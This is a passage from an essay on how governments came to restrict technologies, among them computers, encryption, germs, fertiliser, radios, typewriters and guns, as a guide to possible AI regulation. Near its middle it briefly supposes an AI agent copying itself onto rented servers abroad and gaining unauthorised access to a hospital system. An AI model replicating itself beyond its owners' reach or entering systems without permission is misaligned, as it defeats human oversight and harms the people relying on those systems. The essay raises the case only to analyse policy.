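Between 1968 and 1971, students and other activists attacked or occupied computer centres at North American universities at least 27 times. Larson counted ten attempts to destroy equipment and 17 occupations or shutdowns. At Fresno State College in California, firebombs destroyed a computer worth $1 million. At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, a van bomb wrecked four computers and killed a researcher.

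Many commentators took this for hatred of machines. The political scientist Zbigniew Brzezinski thought humanities students were lashing out at a technological society that had no use for them. Some evidence supported this view. During the Berkeley protests of 1964, students burned the punch cards the university used for registration and carried signs asking not to be folded, spindled or mutilated.

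Larson thinks the commentators were wrong, and the best evidence is a case in Montreal. In 1968 six West Indian students at Sir George Williams University accused a biology professor of marking Black students down. After months of delay the university set up hearings, but the students rejected them and planned to occupy the administrative offices. Then a student newspaper published the minutes of a private meeting at which administrators had worried about protecting the computer centre. The protesters occupied the computer centre instead. For two weeks they kept the machine safe, checking the temperature and humidity, because they needed it intact as leverage. When riot police raided the building in February 1969, students smashed the computers with an axe and a fire broke out.

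In an apparently similar case at New York University in May 1970, about 150 students seized a computer worth at least $2 million and demanded $100,000 towards bail for jailed members of the Black Panthers, a Black political organisation. When they left two days later, a fuse was burning towards jugs of homemade napalm, but two mathematicians put it out in time. Some groups, though, objected to what a particular computer was doing. The target in Wisconsin was an army mathematics centre that was helping with surveillance in Vietnam, and students at Stony Brook in New York occupied a centre over a proposed military contract.

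Larson concedes that nobody can know what every saboteur felt about computers, and he relies on protesters' public statements, which may have been chosen to win support. The order of events in Montreal is harder to dismiss, since the students picked the computer only after learning how much the university feared for it.

The French group CLODO comes closer to the stereotype. Its name stands for a French phrase meaning a committee that liquidates or diverts computers, and is also slang for a tramp. In April 1980 it burned files and machines at the Toulouse offices of two computer companies, Philips Data Systems and CII-Honeywell-Bull. *Memory Loss*, a collection of its texts, dates the group's attacks to 1980–1983 and places most of them in or near Toulouse.

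In a letter to the newspaper *Libération*, CLODO (1980) declared that "the computer is the preferred tool of the dominant". It accused those in power of using computers to exploit people, keep files on them and repress them. Its members said they worked in computing. To prove they had done the burning, they told readers to ask the Philips director about a cartridge belt in a desk drawer. This detail shows that they had been in the office, but not what their profession was. Tréguer (2019), in *Résister aux sociétés de contrôle, subvertir l'informatique dominante*, accepts that they worked in computing and classes CLODO with hackers who had technical skill and opposed the prevailing way of using computers.

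CLODO's distrust of computing may have been widely shared in France. *Has oido hablar de CLODO*, a Spanish pamphlet about the group, cites an April 1979 poll in the newspaper *La Croix* in which 67% of French people distrusted computing, mainly because of surveillance and jobs. However, a pamphlet about a group of arsonists is a poor source for polling data. The attacks did not lead to special rules on owning computers in France or the United States. Arson and bombing were already crimes, and one of the Wisconsin bombers went to prison for arson and second-degree murder.

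### Privacy laws and the Swedish licence

Fear of data banks affected the law more than the attacks did. *National Data Protection Laws before 1980* (2019) examines three of the earliest statutes, passed in the German state of Hesse in 1970, Sweden in 1973 and France in 1978. The Swedish law followed a public argument over the 1970 census, and the French law came after a newspaper revealed in 1974 that the government planned to link official files through a single identity number.

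Americans had similar worries and often blamed the machines. A project at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science (2012) describes a feeling, after the Watergate scandal of the early 1970s, that computers or something equally inhuman were the most dangerous violators of individual freedom. The proposed remedy, however, applied to people. *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (Ware, 1973) summarised a government committee's recommendation for a code of fair practice covering all automated systems that held personal data, with civil and criminal penalties for breaking it. In 1974 Congress passed the narrower Privacy Act, which covered federal agencies.

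Sweden went further by requiring any person, firm or public authority, from July 1973, to get a licence from a new agency, the Data Inspection Board, before keeping personal records on a computer. The law regulated how people used computers and left them free to buy one. But it required permission in advance, like a licence for dynamite, and the same list of names kept on paper needed no licence. Of the rules that came out of public alarm in this period, it came closest to treating the computer itself as a hazard. A new law replaced the licensing system in 1998, by which time almost every business kept personal records on a computer.

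### Accidents, intruders and a software bug

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by the Canadian state company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and several of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons, or fire a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target to produce X-rays. In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed any correction made in that time. It therefore fired the strong beam with no target in the way. The patient was prescribed 180 rads (an older unit of absorbed radiation) and received an estimated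 16,500 to 25,000. An earlier model contained the same software error, but its mechanical safety locks stopped the beam. The Therac-25's designers had removed those locks and relied on the software instead.

The manufacturer of the Therac-25 at first insisted that the machine could not overdose anyone. After the Texas accidents, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared it defective, and in February 1987 the agency asked hospitals to stop using it routinely until the company had fixed it. The repairs included independent hardware locks. In 1990 Congress required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries caused by medical devices, although the Therac-25 was only one of many reasons for that law. The FDA had restricted a machine whose software was at fault, but it did so under its existing powers over radiation equipment, and nobody took the accidents as a reason to inspect office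 computers. The injuries happened out of sight in treatment rooms, unlike the street crashes of self-driving cars decades later.

The false missile warnings could have done far more harm. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the North American air defence command, showed a large Soviet attack because somebody had let data from a test scenario into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off before officers had checked the radars and satellites and found no sign of an attack. In June 1980 there were two more false warnings, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD constantly sent out test messages reporting zero missiles, and a faulty 46-cent chip had changed some of the zeros to twos.

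The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the failures in *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (1981). The air force built a separate test site to keep test data out of the live system and added checks for corrupted messages. These repairs were internal and led to no public law. The false alarms score very high for dread on the checklist in the previous section, but they had no victims, and the body that owned the faulty system was also in charge of fixing it.

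The film *WarGames* (1983) showed the public the same danger. A teenager dials into a military computer from his bedroom, thinks he has found a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to journalist Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), President Reagan watched the film and asked his top general whether it could really happen. A week later, the general told him the problem was much worse than he thought. In the summer of 1983, the police also caught the 414s, a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into computers at a cancer hospital and a nuclear weapons laboratory, among other places. Congress held hearings, and one committee watched a clip of the film.

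Lawmakers had proposed computer crime laws before the film came out. Senator Abraham Ribicoff introduced a federal bill in 1977, and Florida passed its own law in 1978. In 1984 Congress made it a federal crime to break into a computer to get national security secrets or financial records, or to tamper with a government computer. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 added offenses for fraud, damage and trading in passwords. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, since lawmakers already had a draft to work from. Both federal laws punished intruders but left the modem, the device that let a home computer dial another one, on open sale.

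On 2 November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that spread across the early internet by guessing passwords and exploiting errors in common software. Morris had meant it to spread quietly, and it usually checked whether a machine already had a copy. But in case an administrator had faked the sign of an existing copy, it installed itself anyway one time in seven. This happened often enough that machines filled up with copies until they could do nothing else. The usual estimate is that it infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time, though that number began as a rough guess.

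A court convicted Morris under the 1986 act and gave him three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine. Morris appealed, arguing that he had never intended any damage, but the judges ruled in 1991 that the law required only that he intended the unauthorised access. That ruling is relevant to the invented hospital case, where the contractor also meant no harm, although a prosecutor would still have to show that somebody intended the AI agent to get in. The Defense Department also paid for a new emergency response centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate defences against future attacks.

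The year 2000 bug alarmed people before it caused any harm. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900. Nobody could predict which bank, power station or pension system would fail. The US Commerce Department estimated in 1999 that Americans were spending about $100 billion on repairs. When the date came, very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, while others pointed out that countries that had done much less also had few problems. Those countries benefited partly from software that companies elsewhere had fixed.

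In the United States, widespread alarm about computers led to laws that reduced the liability of the companies that made them. A 1998 law protected firms that shared information about the Y2K bug in good faith. The Y2K Act of 1999 gave firms up to 90 days to fix a fault before a customer could sue, and capped some damages against small businesses. Lawmakers feared that lawsuits would discourage firms from admitting problems and distract them from repairs.

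### Limits on fast computers

Governments began controlling computer hardware during the Cold War. From about 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated their limits on trade with communist countries through CoCom, a committee in Paris. CoCom restricted fast computers because they could help design warheads, break codes and track submarines. In the mid-1960s the United States even refused France, an ally, a powerful American computer for its nuclear weapons programme, and the French government responded by funding its own computer industry.

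The US government blocked computer exports for political as well as military reasons. In 1977 the Carter administration stopped the sale of a large computer to the Soviet weather service because the buyers might have used it for weapons work. A year later it blocked the sale of a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS in protest at the trials of dissidents. Once export licences existed, they were also a convenient way to punish the Soviet Union for actions unrelated to computers.

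Every limit needed a measure of speed. In the 1990s the US used one with the cumbersome name "composite theoretical performance", counted in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For a single processor,

performance = R × (1/3 + W/96)

where R is the number of millions of operations a second and W is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For 64-bit numbers the bracket equals 1, and for 32-bit numbers it equals 2/3, since shorter numbers are less useful for precise scientific work. When several processors shared a memory, the first counted in full and each of the others at 75%. Four 64-bit processors, each running at 1,000 million operations a second, would score 1,000 + 3 × 750 = 3,250 MTOPS.

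Choosing the limit was harder than calculating the score. Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart explained how to choose it in *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford study for the US government. A limit cannot usefully be lower than the speed of machines so common, small and cheap that no government can keep track of them. It also should not be higher than the speed that important military work requires. Control makes sense only while the first speed is below the second, and the gap narrows as ordinary computers improve.

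The Clinton administration relied on the study in 1995 when it sorted countries into four groups. The third group included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Military buyers in these countries needed a licence for computers above 2,000 MTOPS, and civilian buyers needed one above 7,000. The GAO later objected that the study had too little evidence about how widely available such computers were, or what rival countries could do with them.

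A scandal then led Congress to tighten the rules. In early 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister announced that a nuclear weapons laboratory had acquired American computers, which turned out to have come from Silicon Graphics. That November Congress passed a law requiring exporters to notify the government before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the third group, even to a civilian buyer. If an agency objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise the limit, but the change would take effect only 180 days after a report to Congress.

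Ordinary computers soon caught up, and the administration kept raising the ceiling for civilian buyers in the third group.

| Announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |

The limit rose about twelvefold in a little over five years, doubling every 17 or 18 months, roughly as fast as computer chips were improving. In December 2000 the GAO called the system ineffective, partly because a buyer could link many small, unrestricted computers into one fast one. Since 2022 the United States has revived this kind of control with its limits on AI chips.

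### A desktop computer and a games console

In August 1999 Apple introduced the Power Mac G4, a home computer whose faster versions exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS limit. Clinton had already announced a higher limit, but the 180 days had not run out, so Apple faced restrictions on exports to about 50 countries until January 2000. The company made a television advertisement with tanks around the computer, and boasted that the US government had classed it as a weapon. This was an exaggeration, since the rule covered exports to certain countries and anyone in the United States could buy a G4 in a shop. Apple evidently expected its customers to be impressed rather than frightened.

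In April 2000, a month after Sony released the PlayStation 2, Japanese officials also put the console and its memory card under export control as goods with possible military uses. The graphics processor was fast enough that somebody might adapt it to guide a missile, and the card contained encryption. Shipments worth more than 50,000 yen needed permission. A console cost 39,800 yen, so a traveller could take one abroad freely but would need permission for two. Sony got permission and launched the console in America that October.

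In both cases, a consumer product exceeded a speed threshold that officials had set in a general rule. Neither country intended its rule to restrict home computers or consoles, and no accident had prompted either rule.

### Encryption as a munition

For most of the Cold War, the United States also listed encryption as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles. Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, and the rule covered software that did this as well as devices. It was an early attempt by a government to control a program as though it were a weapon, so it resembles controlling an AI model more than controlling a chip.

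Exporters could get approval most easily for weak encryption with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup> possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found a 40-bit key from a Netscape web browser in eight days using spare time on about 120 workstations. A 56-bit key would have taken him 65,536 times as long. American companies complained that foreign rivals could sell better protection.

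Software was also much easier to move than computers. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, an encryption program that soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal officials investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. In another case officials let a textbook on encryption leave the country but demanded a licence for a disk with the same code on it. In 1999 a federal appeals court found that the rules on source code, the text that programmers write, restricted free speech. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and in January 2000 the government dropped most limits on ordinary encryption products.

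The government also tried to build control into hardware. The Clipper chip, announced in 1993, would have encrypted telephone calls while government agencies held copies of the keys, so that the police could listen with a warrant. In a *Time*/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans in 1994, 80% opposed the chip after hearing what it did. The project failed. The public was more alarmed by government access to the chip than by what criminals might do with encryption.

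### Does the motive explain the kind of rule?

The division between public alarm and military rivalry works best for the computer crime laws, which followed a frightening film and a wave of break-ins, and for CoCom, which had little to do with public opinion. Several other cases are harder to classify. Worry about privacy led Sweden to require licences in advance. The FDA pulled the Therac-25 out of routine use for no military purpose and without much public alarm. The missile warnings frightened people because of military rivalry, but did not lead to restrictions on computers. The Clipper chip came mainly from the needs of the police.

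The 1997 law is perhaps the most interesting exception, because an embarrassing incident led to tighter control of computers. But legislators were alarmed about a Russian weapons laboratory rather than the computers themselves, and it is hard to imagine them passing the same rule if the same computers had failed in an American hospital.

Another explanation is that governments controlled computers when they could not expect to punish the person who misused them. American courts could sentence Morris, so a law against his conduct was enough. They had no power over Russian weapons designers, so withholding the machines was one of Washington's few options. The same reasoning helps explain Sweden's controls, since people there would rarely have found out that somebody had misused their records. It also fits the Therac-25, because the fault was in the machine and the operator in Texas had done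 nothing that punishment could correct.

This explanation fits more of the cases, but it comes from looking back at about a dozen of them, and a determined defender could stretch the military explanation to fit them too. None of the accidents killed more than a few people, so they are also a weak guide to the effects of a much larger disaster. If the response depends on rivalry, an AI accident at home should bring only new rules on conduct. If it depends on whether the culprit is within reach, the hospital outage would still end in a lawsuit against the contractor. But if an agent had copied itself onto rented servers in several countries, legislators would have no more reach over its owner than they had over the Russian laboratory.

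## How did other everyday technologies come under tight control?

If governments control an object mainly when they cannot punish whoever misuses it, the same pattern should appear outside computing. American shops once sold radium water and X-rayed children's feet. Thousands of amateurs ran radio stations from home, and a laboratory in Maryland posted plague bacteria to a man who ordered them on a convincing letterhead. Governments eventually banned or restricted all of these. Fertiliser and rifles have killed far more people, yet both are still fairly easy to buy in the United States.

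### Radium tonics and X-rays for shoes

Marie and Pierre Curie discovered radium, a radioactive metal, in 1898. By the 1920s manufacturers were putting it into tonics, face creams and the luminous paint on watch dials, and many buyers associated it with health and energy. The maker of Radithor sold more than 400,000 bottles of the American tonic, which was distilled water containing a little radium.

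The first clear injuries from radium were among factory workers who painted watch dials. The women shaped their brushes with their lips and swallowed some radium each time. Radium behaves chemically like calcium, so it collects in bone, and many of the women developed decaying jaws, fractures or cancer. Their employers disputed the cause for years, until five of the women won a settlement from the U.S. Radium Corporation in 1928. In 1932 radium poisoning also killed Eben Byers, a wealthy industrialist and former amateur golf champion who had drunk well over a thousand bottles of the radium drink Radithor.

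A few months before Byers died, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading business practices, had ordered Radithor's maker to stop advertising it as safe and healing. The order restricted only the company's advertising. The Food and Drug Administration could do little, because the law then mostly targeted false labels and Radithor did contain radium. Congress gave the agency power over dangerous drugs in 1938, after a different medicine had killed more than 100 people. By then hardly anyone was drinking radium, because the publicity around Byers had ruined the market.

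Doctors kept using radium to treat cancer, and watches with radium dials stayed on sale for decades. When Congress set up federal licensing for uranium and other nuclear materials after the Second World War, it left radium out. States regulated it, but the federal nuclear regulator gained authority over it only in 2005, 73 years after Byers died.

The shoe-fitting fluoroscope was an X-ray machine that showed customers the bones of their feet inside a new pair of shoes. According to *Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscope (ca. 1930-1940)*, from ORAU's radiation museum in Tennessee, customers effectively stood on the X-ray tube, with one millimetre of aluminium in between. A typical exposure lasted 20 seconds, and some models had a lower setting for children. Smithsonian Magazine's *Better Feet Through Radiation* quotes the historians Jacalyn Duffin and Charles Hayter, who called the machine "an elaborate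 form of advertising designed to sell shoes".

American shops had about 10,000 shoe-fitting X-ray machines at the peak in the early 1950s. The Wisconsin Historical Society describes research showing that a high percentage of them gave off radiation at levels dangerous to staff and customers. Milwaukee began regulating how and where shops could use them in November 1950, and in 1957 Pennsylvania became the first state to ban them. The society counts 34 states with bans by 1960, while Lawrence (2008) counts 33 by 1970. Some of the remaining states required a licensed physician to operate the machine, which must have made it useless to most shoe shops.

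No victim of the shoe machines became as famous as Byers. A British medical journal reported a case of radiation damage in 1957, but according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Here's Looking at You, Kids*, researchers have yet to establish whether the machines caused any ill effects. Health officials acted first, in response to measurements rather than a disaster. Shopkeepers had little reason to resist, because well-informed customers had begun to find the machines off-putting. A state that banned the machines in 1960 was mostly removing equipment that the trade no longer wanted.

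### Germs by post

For most of the twentieth century, American laboratories could order dangerous bacteria for research by post with little formality. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, made 751 people ill by spreading salmonella on restaurant salad bars to keep voters at home during a county election. The commune, which had its own medical laboratory, had bought the bacteria from a commercial supplier. Courts jailed two of the organisers, but Congress made no new rule about who could buy such bacteria.

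Nobody was hurt in the case that did change the law. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio white supremacist, ordered plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, the world's largest store of microorganisms. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Man Arrested in Probe of Illegal Shipment of Plague Bacteria*, a telephone operator at the collection became suspicious and the authorities found out. Police seized homemade explosives and the freeze-dried bacteria, which Harris had not yet revived.

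Prosecutors then struggled to find a serious crime to charge Harris with under the law on conduct. The first charge, receiving stolen property, carried at most 18 months in jail and a $2,500 fine. According to the Washington Post's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*, he eventually admitted one count of wire fraud, got 18 months' probation, and was ordered to stop saying that he worked for the CIA.

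Congress responded in 1996 with Section 511 of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, under which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) required laboratories to register before sending or receiving listed agents such as anthrax and plague. The main exemption, reported in a trade newsletter under the headline *Clinical specimens exempt from CDC regs*, let hospitals handle patients' samples normally unless they isolated a listed agent. The rule also covered only transfers, so a laboratory that already had anthrax could keep it without telling anyone, as long as it never sent any out.

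Letters containing anthrax began arriving at American media and Senate offices in autumn 2001. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*, an official history, they made 22 people ill, killed five of them, and frightened millions more. In June 2002, Congress extended the controls on listed biological agents to cover possession as well as transfers. Laboratories that held these agents had to register, and the people handling them had to pass a background check.

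Officials still needed time to put the controls on select agents and toxins into practice. According to the Federal Register's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2005), interim rules on possession, use and transfer came out in December 2002, and officials amended them in November 2003 to allow provisional certificates. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2005) took effect in April 2005, three and a half years after the 2001 attacks. Diagnostic laboratories kept an exemption as long as they reported any agents or toxins they found and promptly destroyed them or transferred them to a registered laboratory.

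The FBI later concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines, had sent the anthrax letters. He died in 2008 before any trial, and a scientific panel found in 2011 that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, a register of laboratories would not have stopped the attack, because Ivins's laboratory would have been on it. Public fear drove the 2002 law, but it extended a system officials had set up for a different kind of culprit.

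### Fertiliser in America and Europe

Ammonium nitrate is a cheap fertiliser and, when mixed with fuel oil, a standard explosive for mines and quarries. On 16 April 1947 a fire broke out on a ship carrying about 2,300 tons of it in the port of Texas City. The fire set off explosions that killed at least 581 people, more than 100 times as many as the 2001 anthrax letters. The main results were stricter rules for loading and shipping the fertiliser, and a long fight over compensation, which Congress settled with a special law in 1955. Farmers could still buy as much as before, because most people blamed the disaster on careless handling.

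Timothy McVeigh and Terry Nichols built the truck bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in April 1995. They used about two tons of fertiliser, which Nichols had bought from a Kansas farm supplier under a false name. The 1996 law that restricted sending germs by post was largely a response to this bombing, but for fertiliser it only ordered a study, including of whether common chemicals could be made useless for bombs.

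Congress did not order controls on ammonium nitrate sales until December 2007. The Department of Homeland Security's proposed rule, *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* (2011), would require buyers and sellers to apply for a registration number, and the department would check each applicant against its database of suspected terrorists. The public comment period closed in December 2011. Almost four years later, the department was still reviewing those comments, according to the Medill National Security Zone's *Congress pushes for rules on explosive fertilizer* (2015).

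Another disaster did not speed up the ammonium nitrate security rule. In April 2013, about 30 tons of the chemical exploded during a fire at a fertiliser store in West, Texas. According to GAO's *Chemical Safety* (2014), the blast killed at least 14 people and damaged schools, homes and a nursing home. The explosion raised questions about storage and inspection, which a rule designed to keep fertiliser away from terrorists would barely have addressed. CISA, the federal cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, later inherited the rule. The last step listed in its *Ammonium Nitrate Security Statutes and Regulations* is a round of comments that closed in September 2019, 24 years after the Oklahoma City bombing.

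The European Union started later but completed its controls. It drew up a plan on explosives in 2008, after the bombings in Madrid and London, and from 2010 it barred sales of strong ammonium nitrate fertiliser to the general public. A 2013 regulation restricted several other bomb ingredients and required sellers to report suspicious purchases. Its 2019 replacement set the current limit for ammonium nitrate at 16% nitrogen by weight. Pure ammonium nitrate is 35% nitrogen, so a product at the limit is about 46% ammonium nitrate. Members of the public cannot buy ammonium nitrate products at or above that limit, even with a licence.

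The European rule still lets farmers and other professional users buy the stronger ammonium nitrate fertiliser, which probably explains much of why it took effect and the American proposal did not. The American proposal would have required every farmer who used the product to apply for a registration number and every rural dealer to check it, while the European rule mostly affected gardeners, who could switch to a weaker fertiliser. The American law also covered only ammonium nitrate, although bombers can use other chemicals. A National Academies study described in CISA's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* later examined a wider list of chemicals and compared several ways of controlling them.

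The European exemption for farmers has an obvious weakness. Before the July 2011 attacks in Norway, which is outside the EU but follows many of its market rules, Anders Behring Breivik registered a farming business so that he could order fertiliser for a bomb. The exemption made the rule politically possible, but it left this method available. European officials led the change throughout, amid terrorist attacks, and most shoppers probably never noticed it.

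### Radio stations and typewriters

In two other cases governments took control of machines for handling information, before or without any accident.

Until late 1912, anyone in the United States could set up a radio transmitter without a licence. A new law then introduced licences and, as United States Early Radio History's *Pioneering Amateurs (1900-1917)* explains, confined most amateurs to a wavelength of 200 metres, which limited their range. The hobby remained popular. The American Radio Relay League had about 3,000 members in early 1917, according to its *Centennial of Amateur Radio Blackout for World War I* (2017), and there were many more amateurs outside it.

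On 6 April 1917, the day the United States declared war on Germany, President Wilson ordered the navy to take over the radio stations it needed and allowed it to close the rest. *Executive Order No. 2585* (Office of the Historian, 1917) cites the 1912 radio law as its authority, so no new law was needed. Naval officers told amateurs to disconnect their aerials, disable their sets for both sending and receiving, and return a form confirming they had done so. The magazine QST (1917) described the aerials of "tens of thousands of us" coming down. Ten days later, a newspaper report in Utah Digital Newspapers listed confiscation of equipment as the penalty for defiance.

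Officials closed all private radio stations because they were worried about spies, though no amateur had caused a disaster. Only stations run by the government were exempt. Hugo Gernsback (1917), who published a magazine for radio enthusiasts, called the closure absurd and argued that amateurs could help to catch spies, but he did not persuade the navy. Some local officials went further than the law. United States Early Radio History reproduces a newspaper headline from that month in which a city manager declared it treason to possess a wireless station.

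Enforcement depended on how easily a machine could be detected. Anyone with a receiver can hear a working transmitter, but a receiver is silent. Radio Amateur News (1919) reported that officials shut the transmitters fairly quickly but had great difficulty finding hidden receivers, and sent trained observers, many of them former amateurs, to look for secret aerials. Amateurs regained permission to use radio in 1919. A large data centre is more like the transmitter because its power lines and cooling plant are easy to spot, while a gaming card in a bedroom is more like the receiver.

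Romania's typewriter decree of 1983 had an older origin than most accounts suggest. The CIA's *Purpose of Decree of 9 July 1950* (1950), a report the agency marked as unevaluated, describes an order requiring owners of typewriters and copying machines to register with the police. The order was meant to stop anonymous leaflets and insulting letters to officials, so typewriters were already under suspicion in Romania more than three decades before the later decree.

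More leaflets appeared in the early 1980s. Amnesty International's *Romania* (1987) describes a building worker who was sentenced to nine years in prison in 1982 after reportedly making a speech and handing out leaflets from scaffolding. In April 1983, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *Situation Report* (1983) covered new restrictions on typewriters and copiers, and Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter* said the decree took effect on 28 April. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Human rights in Romania* (1989) dates it to October 1985. That can't be right for the original decree unless the 1983 reports are all wrong.

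According to the Canadian summary, typewriter owners needed police authorisation, nobody could lend or rent out a machine, and buying or inheriting one required permission. Owners also had to explain why they needed a typewriter, according to the Associated Press's *From typewriters registered with police to smart phones* (2014). A 1986 essay published by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media adds that owners took their machines to the police station every year to show that they had not tampered with the keys. Typewriters differ slightly in the shape and alignment of their letters, so a sample on file could help the police match a leaflet to a machine.

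In practice, the exemption went to people the police trusted. The Eighth Hungarian Tribe (1983), an émigré paper fiercely hostile to the regime, reported that "loyal citizens" received permits while others lost their machines without compensation. It also described an 84-year-old widow jailed for three months over her late husband's typewriter, which was too heavy for her to carry down from the attic. The story may be true, but no other source confirms it.

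Romania's criminal code already set 5 to 15 years in prison for propaganda against the socialist state, but the police lacked a way to find out who had written it. The register was supposed to provide one, and it did not work very well. In May 1983, within weeks of the decree taking effect, police arrested Radu Filipescu, an electronics worker, because they caught him delivering leaflets by hand on the street, not because the register led them to him. According to Amnesty International, they found printing equipment and about 2,000 more leaflets at his home.

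### The same weapon in two countries

On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people in and around Port Arthur, a historic site in Tasmania. He killed most of them with semi-automatic rifles, which reload themselves after each shot. Australian farmers and sport shooters had long owned such rifles. Each state made its own gun laws, and Tasmania's were among the loosest.

Australia's federal and state governments agreed on a common set of rules only 12 days later. They banned most semi-automatic rifles and many shotguns for ordinary owners, required registration of every gun, and made buyers show a good reason other than self-defence for having one. Some farmers and professional shooters could still get restricted guns if they proved a need. The government then bought back about 650,000 weapons, perhaps a fifth of those in the country, and paid for them by temporarily raising a health tax.

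A national committee on violence had already recommended many of these proposals in 1990, after two mass shootings in Melbourne. The political prospects had been so poor that in 1987 Barrie Unsworth, the premier of New South Wales, said it would take a massacre in Tasmania to get gun reform in Australia.

On 14 December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook, a primary school in Connecticut, again mainly with a semi-automatic rifle. President Obama asked for a ban on many such rifles and for background checks on nearly all gun sales, and in polls about nine in ten Americans supported the checks. In April 2013 a compromise that would have extended checks to gun shows and online sales got 54 votes in the Senate, six fewer than it needed, and the rifle ban got 40. Congress passed no significant gun law until 2022, after another school shooting, and that law was much weaker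 than the Australian one.

In both countries, grieving families appeared on television and campaigners had been promoting draft measures for years, so neither public horror nor a shortage of proposals can explain the difference. Three other differences between the countries seem more important.

Opponents of gun control were better organised in the United States than in Australia. The National Rifle Association had millions of members, and many politicians believed it could end their careers. Australian gun owners also held large rallies, but Prime Minister John Howard led the conservative side of politics and had just won a large majority. The Labor opposition supported him, so gun owners had no major party to turn to.

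Australia and the United States also differed in how many people owned guns and why. At least a third of American households had a gun, and many owners wanted it for protection, so news of a massacre could be a reason to buy another. Alarm therefore increased the number of guns in the United States, though it had reduced the number in Australia. The economists Phillip Levine and Robin McKnight estimated in 2017 that Americans bought about three million extra guns in the months after Sandy Hook.

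The two countries' institutions also differed. Australia's federal government could not write state gun laws, but it controlled imports and could pay for the buyback, and the states cooperated. An American federal bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 2008 that the constitution protects an individual's right to own a gun. Connecticut and New York, which did not have to follow the Senate's rules, both passed much stricter laws within four months of the shooting. They faced the same constitution and gun lobby, which suggests that the obstacles in Congress mattered a good deal. The evidence isn't conclusive, because both states also favoured gun control more than the country as a whole did.

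AI chips only partly resemble these cases. A small number of institutions hold most of them, as with dangerous germs, so governments would not need to collect them from individual households. But the biggest owners of AI chips are among the richest companies in the world and don't depend on public grants as university microbiologists do. Personal computers are more like American guns, but they have even more owners, who are even less willing to give them up.

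### The cases against the checklist

The table applies the checklist of seven drivers to these cases. Each entry is a judgement, and reasonable people would change several of them.

| Case | Dread | Unfamiliar | Visible victims | Agreed cause | Draft ready | Easy target | Weak opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radium tonics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Eventually | No | Yes | Yes | Order on advertising; sales collapsed |
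| Shoe X-rays | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | State bans |
| Germs, 1995 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Register of transfers |
| Germs, 2001 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Register of possession |
| Fertiliser, Texas City | Partly | Partly | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes | No | Rules on handling |
| Fertiliser, Oklahoma City | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Sales rule unfinished in 2019 |
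| Fertiliser, EU | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No sales to the public |
| Amateur radio, 1917 | No | No | No | No accident | Yes | Partly | Yes | Closure until 1919 |
| Typewriters, 1983 | No | No | No | No accident | Yes | Partly | Yes | Police register |
| Guns, Australia | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Bans, register, buyback |
| Guns, US Congress | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | No major law until 2022 |

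Of the possible explanations for tight control, weak opposition fits the cases best. Wherever a government took firm control of an object, the people who might have stopped it were few, divided, exempt from the rule or powerless. Unfamiliarity with the object is a poor explanation, since everyone in Australia knew what a rifle was. The presence of visible victims is only a slightly better one.

This pattern is not an established finding, because it is easy to call opponents weak once they have lost. If the American fertiliser rule had gone through in 2012, farm suppliers would probably be listed in the same table as divided. A fair test would measure opposition beforehand, for example by counting owners, lobbying money or the seats where a group can swing an election.

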